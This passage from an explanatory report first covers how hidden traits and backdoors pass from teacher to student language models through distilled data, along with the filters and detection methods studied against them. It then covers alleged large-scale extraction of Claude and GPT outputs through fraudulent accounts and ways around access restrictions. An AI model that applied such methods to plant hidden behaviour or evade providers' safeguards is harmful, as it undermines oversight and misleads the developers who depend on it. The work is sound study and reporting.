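Filtering can still help with ordinary prose. In the phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to hint at this preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". After a different model filtered a fresh set of answers, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. Such hints probably also explain why phantom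 transfer works between model families, where number lists mostly fail to pass on traits.

The most informative test is a matched control, in which the developer trains one copy of the student on the sibling's answers and another on answers to the same prompts from a model without the suspected trait, then compares them. Both copies need the full dataset, because a trial with 1,000 examples would have missed most of the traits in Dong's experiments. The comparison should use both the system prompt from training and the one planned for release, because the wolf preference in Nief's experiments barely showed under the wrong prompt.

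Several groups are developing ways to detect a trait without knowing what to look for. Hu's method searches for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset. On number lists, 18 of the 20 prompts it found mentioned the teacher's animal. It succeeded even on data that had not changed the student's behaviour. On Tülu's pairs it worked for most students but sometimes returned irrelevant text. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only a student's weights to identify its trait in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, and succeeded for nearly every student they tested. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that can prevent traits from transferring without harming performance on the intended task.

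How much of this happens in commercial training is unknown. In nearly all the experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher one strong trait and used no other source of data. Real datasets mix many sources, and Hu's group found that the effect weakened as they replaced the teacher's lists with neutral ones. Most of the open-weight students had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Cloud's most consistent results came from fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its API, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether that service uses LoRA.

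Most of the traits were also simple, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. More complex traits have given mixed results. Feng's group tested a backdoor that made a teacher answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The backdoor passed to LoRA students through number lists but not to fully fine-tuned students. An ability to count letters passed to both, though full fine-tuning transferred only about half as much as LoRA did.

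It is also unclear what happens to a trait after it reaches the first student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that it fades only slowly when further models train on one another's output. But a commercial model goes through preference training and reinforcement learning after SFT, and these experiments mostly stop after one stage. A more realistic test would mix answers from a sibling model with an accidental fault into a full SFT dataset, then check whether the fault remains after the later stages.

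## Open models accused of training on Claude and GPT outputs

The university groups that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 said openly which models' answers they had used. In 2026, American companies and officials accused the Chinese developers of several leading open-weight models of secretly collecting answers from Claude and GPT on a far larger scale. The dispute raised the question of how much of an open model's ability comes from its own developer's work.

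### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had gained access through resellers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's requests concerned programming and tool use. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against written criteria.

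OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek too. According to a disclosure quoted by Just Security, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In April, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made its own accusation the same month.

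Anthropic's figures were much higher by September. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
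| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals don't equal the number of training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, and Xiaomi had Claude judge some answers. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies to them as their own models' work, and collected exchanges for training. Those customers may not have known that a second company was reading their prompts, and some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Anthropic says the other two developers relied on resellers' records. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with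 Claude, and MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The six included StepFun, which earlier accusations had not named.

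DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. The Chinese government answered the September advisory within a day. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Chen and Li (2026) quote the statement at length in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

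### What Chinese documents show

To find evidence that did not depend on the American companies, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published on 17 November and carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation from American models as a mainstream industrial practice in China.

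Some researchers described their methods in detail. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans.

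These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, because the people who did the work wrote them. They provide little evidence about the secret campaigns that Anthropic alleges. A few thousand examples in a research project are also not comparable to the training data of a flagship model. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to distil American models.

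### Inferring the teacher from the finished model

Anthropic bases its case on network addresses, payment details, and the timing and content of requests. Outsiders can't see those records, so many look for signs of the teacher model in the finished model. The best-known sign is output from another company's model that identifies the model as Claude or ChatGPT.

*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* offers a plausible explanation for why Chinese models call themselves Claude. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict a teacher's text learns clusters of tokens that recur in it, and he thinks the developers of these models trained them on Claude's reasoning. But a base model can also learn that an assistant is usually called ChatGPT or Claude from the many chatbot conversations now on the web. Public datasets of ChatGPT conversations, such as WildChat,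 can have the same effect during post-training.

A model calling itself Claude is stronger evidence of distillation if models that weren't distilled from Claude rarely do so. Suppose 80% of models trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and 20% of other models do too. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on Claude's answers should raise that to 80% after seeing it use the name. If chatbot text on the web has led 60% of the other models to use the name, the probability rises only to 57%. Outsiders rarely know which of these situations applies.

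The name a model gives itself can point to the wrong teacher. In Dong's experiments, the Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity, though a Qwen model wrote its training data. The absence of a teacher's name is also weak evidence that the teacher wasn't used, since a developer can delete the name from the data or train the model to give a different one.

Matching phrasing is harder to remove, and models trained on another model's outputs pick it up. The 2023 models trained to imitate ChatGPT used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT did. But a model can also pick up a style indirectly. If one developer trains a model on GPT-4o's answers and a second developer trains on that model's answers, the second model may sound like GPT-4o even though its developer never sent OpenAI a request. Preference training with GPT-4 as the judge can also shift a model towards the style GPT-4 rates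 highly.

A statistical fingerprint covers many small regularities beyond a few shared phrases, such as how often a model uses each word or how it begins its sentences. With enough text, a classifier may be able to tell two models apart by differences that no reader would notice. But a fingerprint measures only resemblance, so it can't show whether a match came from direct training, an intermediary, or shared web text. Rewriting the teacher's answers before training would make the fingerprint harder to detect, and later reinforcement learning changes the student's style further. Several matching signs are weaker evidence than they seem if they could all have come from the same public dataset.

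If Moonshot sometimes rerouted customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies, as Anthropic alleges, a researcher who used Moonshot's service to compare Kimi with Claude may have compared Claude with itself. Testing the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

The most convincing test would be a matched control, but only the model's developer has the data needed for one. Anthropic's records are therefore better evidence of who collected Claude's answers than anything in the finished models. The company has published its counts and conclusions, but not the records.

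### How much did the answers help?

The accusers say Chinese companies benefit greatly from distilling American models. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. The three agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a joint report of 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction.

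The public evidence for these statements mostly shows how many requests the developers sent, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the September disclosures. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. That would be the most relevant evidence, but the company gave no scores or description of the experiments. It also competes with the developers it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips.

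Lambert thinks the benefit is real but much smaller. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February), he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but he considered the other two companies' data enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the SFT data for Olmo 3.

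Lambert's main argument is that a teacher's text can help a model get started during SFT, especially in a domain where the developer has little data of its own. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect some answers from frontier models there and gain a few months. After that, the model has to improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which a teacher can't supply. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the teacher's share of the final result shrinks.

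Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand consider this unlikely in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, because a large run can involve tens of millions of attempts, and grading them all with the strongest commercial models would be very expensive and slow. A developer's own smaller grader might work just as well.

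Lambert also points to a puzzle seen in OpenThoughts, that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers have repeatedly tried stronger models in place of QwQ-32B without getting better students. He says he doesn't know whether Claude's reasoning would make an Olmo model smarter. This weakens the claim that access to Claude guarantees a large gain, but Chinese developers may have solved a problem that open researchers haven't.

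New allegations have emerged since Lambert's first reply. DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July were 80 times its February total, so the argument that it barely used Claude no longer holds. Anthropic also now alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Lambert says that good prompts and environments are among the hardest things to produce. If Claude supplied many of them, it helped with the stage from which he expects most of the gains, even though the model being trained wrote its own attempts.

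DeepSeek's 2025 experiments offer some support to both sides. Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a small student model, but the teacher, R1, improved at mathematics largely through reinforcement learning. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations likewise told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a base model on Claude's answers and another on an open model's, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, doubts that anyone will publish such a test, because a developer would have to reveal how it obtained the data. The public also doesn't know how many of the collected exchanges were kept after filtering, or how much of each model's training data they made up.

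The effect on safety hasn't been measured either. Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, but the 2023 models trained on ChatGPT outputs picked up many of its refusals. Both can be true because the 2023 models were trained on broad conversations that included some refusals, while the recent campaigns mostly targeted programming, tool use and reasoning.

### Terms, datasets and law

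Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, but providers' terms broadly limit the use of a model's output to develop competing models. According to Interconnects, academics and open developers in the United States worried a great deal about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and by February 2026 no provider had taken action against a smaller developer. A university group can find this reassuring, but it does not mean the group has permission.

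The rules are less clear for public datasets. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings, and Tülu 3's training data contains many answers from GPT-4o. Someone who downloads such a dataset may never have had an OpenAI account, but the dataset's licence doesn't necessarily settle what they may do with the text. A developer who wants to release a commercial model therefore needs to know which model wrote each part of the data, and many dataset pages don't make this easy to find.

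Developers can avoid the closed models by paying human judges, as Nvidia did, or by using open models as teachers and judges. OpenThoughts, Geng's group and Ai2 used open models with little or no loss in test scores. But an open model may itself have been trained on a closed model's outputs. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 partly on Claude's text, so a developer who switches to one of those models to avoid Claude could still be relying on Claude's text indirectly.

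Providers have also begun to make it harder to train other models on their outputs. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. Some ordinary developers had to update their software as a result, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic had already tightened its checks on educational and security research accounts in February, which may affect academic groups more than the companies it was trying to stop.

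By late 2026, official action consisted mostly of warnings and proposals. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to the firms on it, and Zhipu was already listed. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation. The House chairmen also recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

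Such measures could affect open developers even if they never use Claude or GPT, because many start from Chinese base models. In July, Lambert expected that any restriction on those models might come as vague legal threats rather than a clear ban. He and Brand argued that this would weaken American companies' defences against hackers, since attackers elsewhere could keep using the same models.
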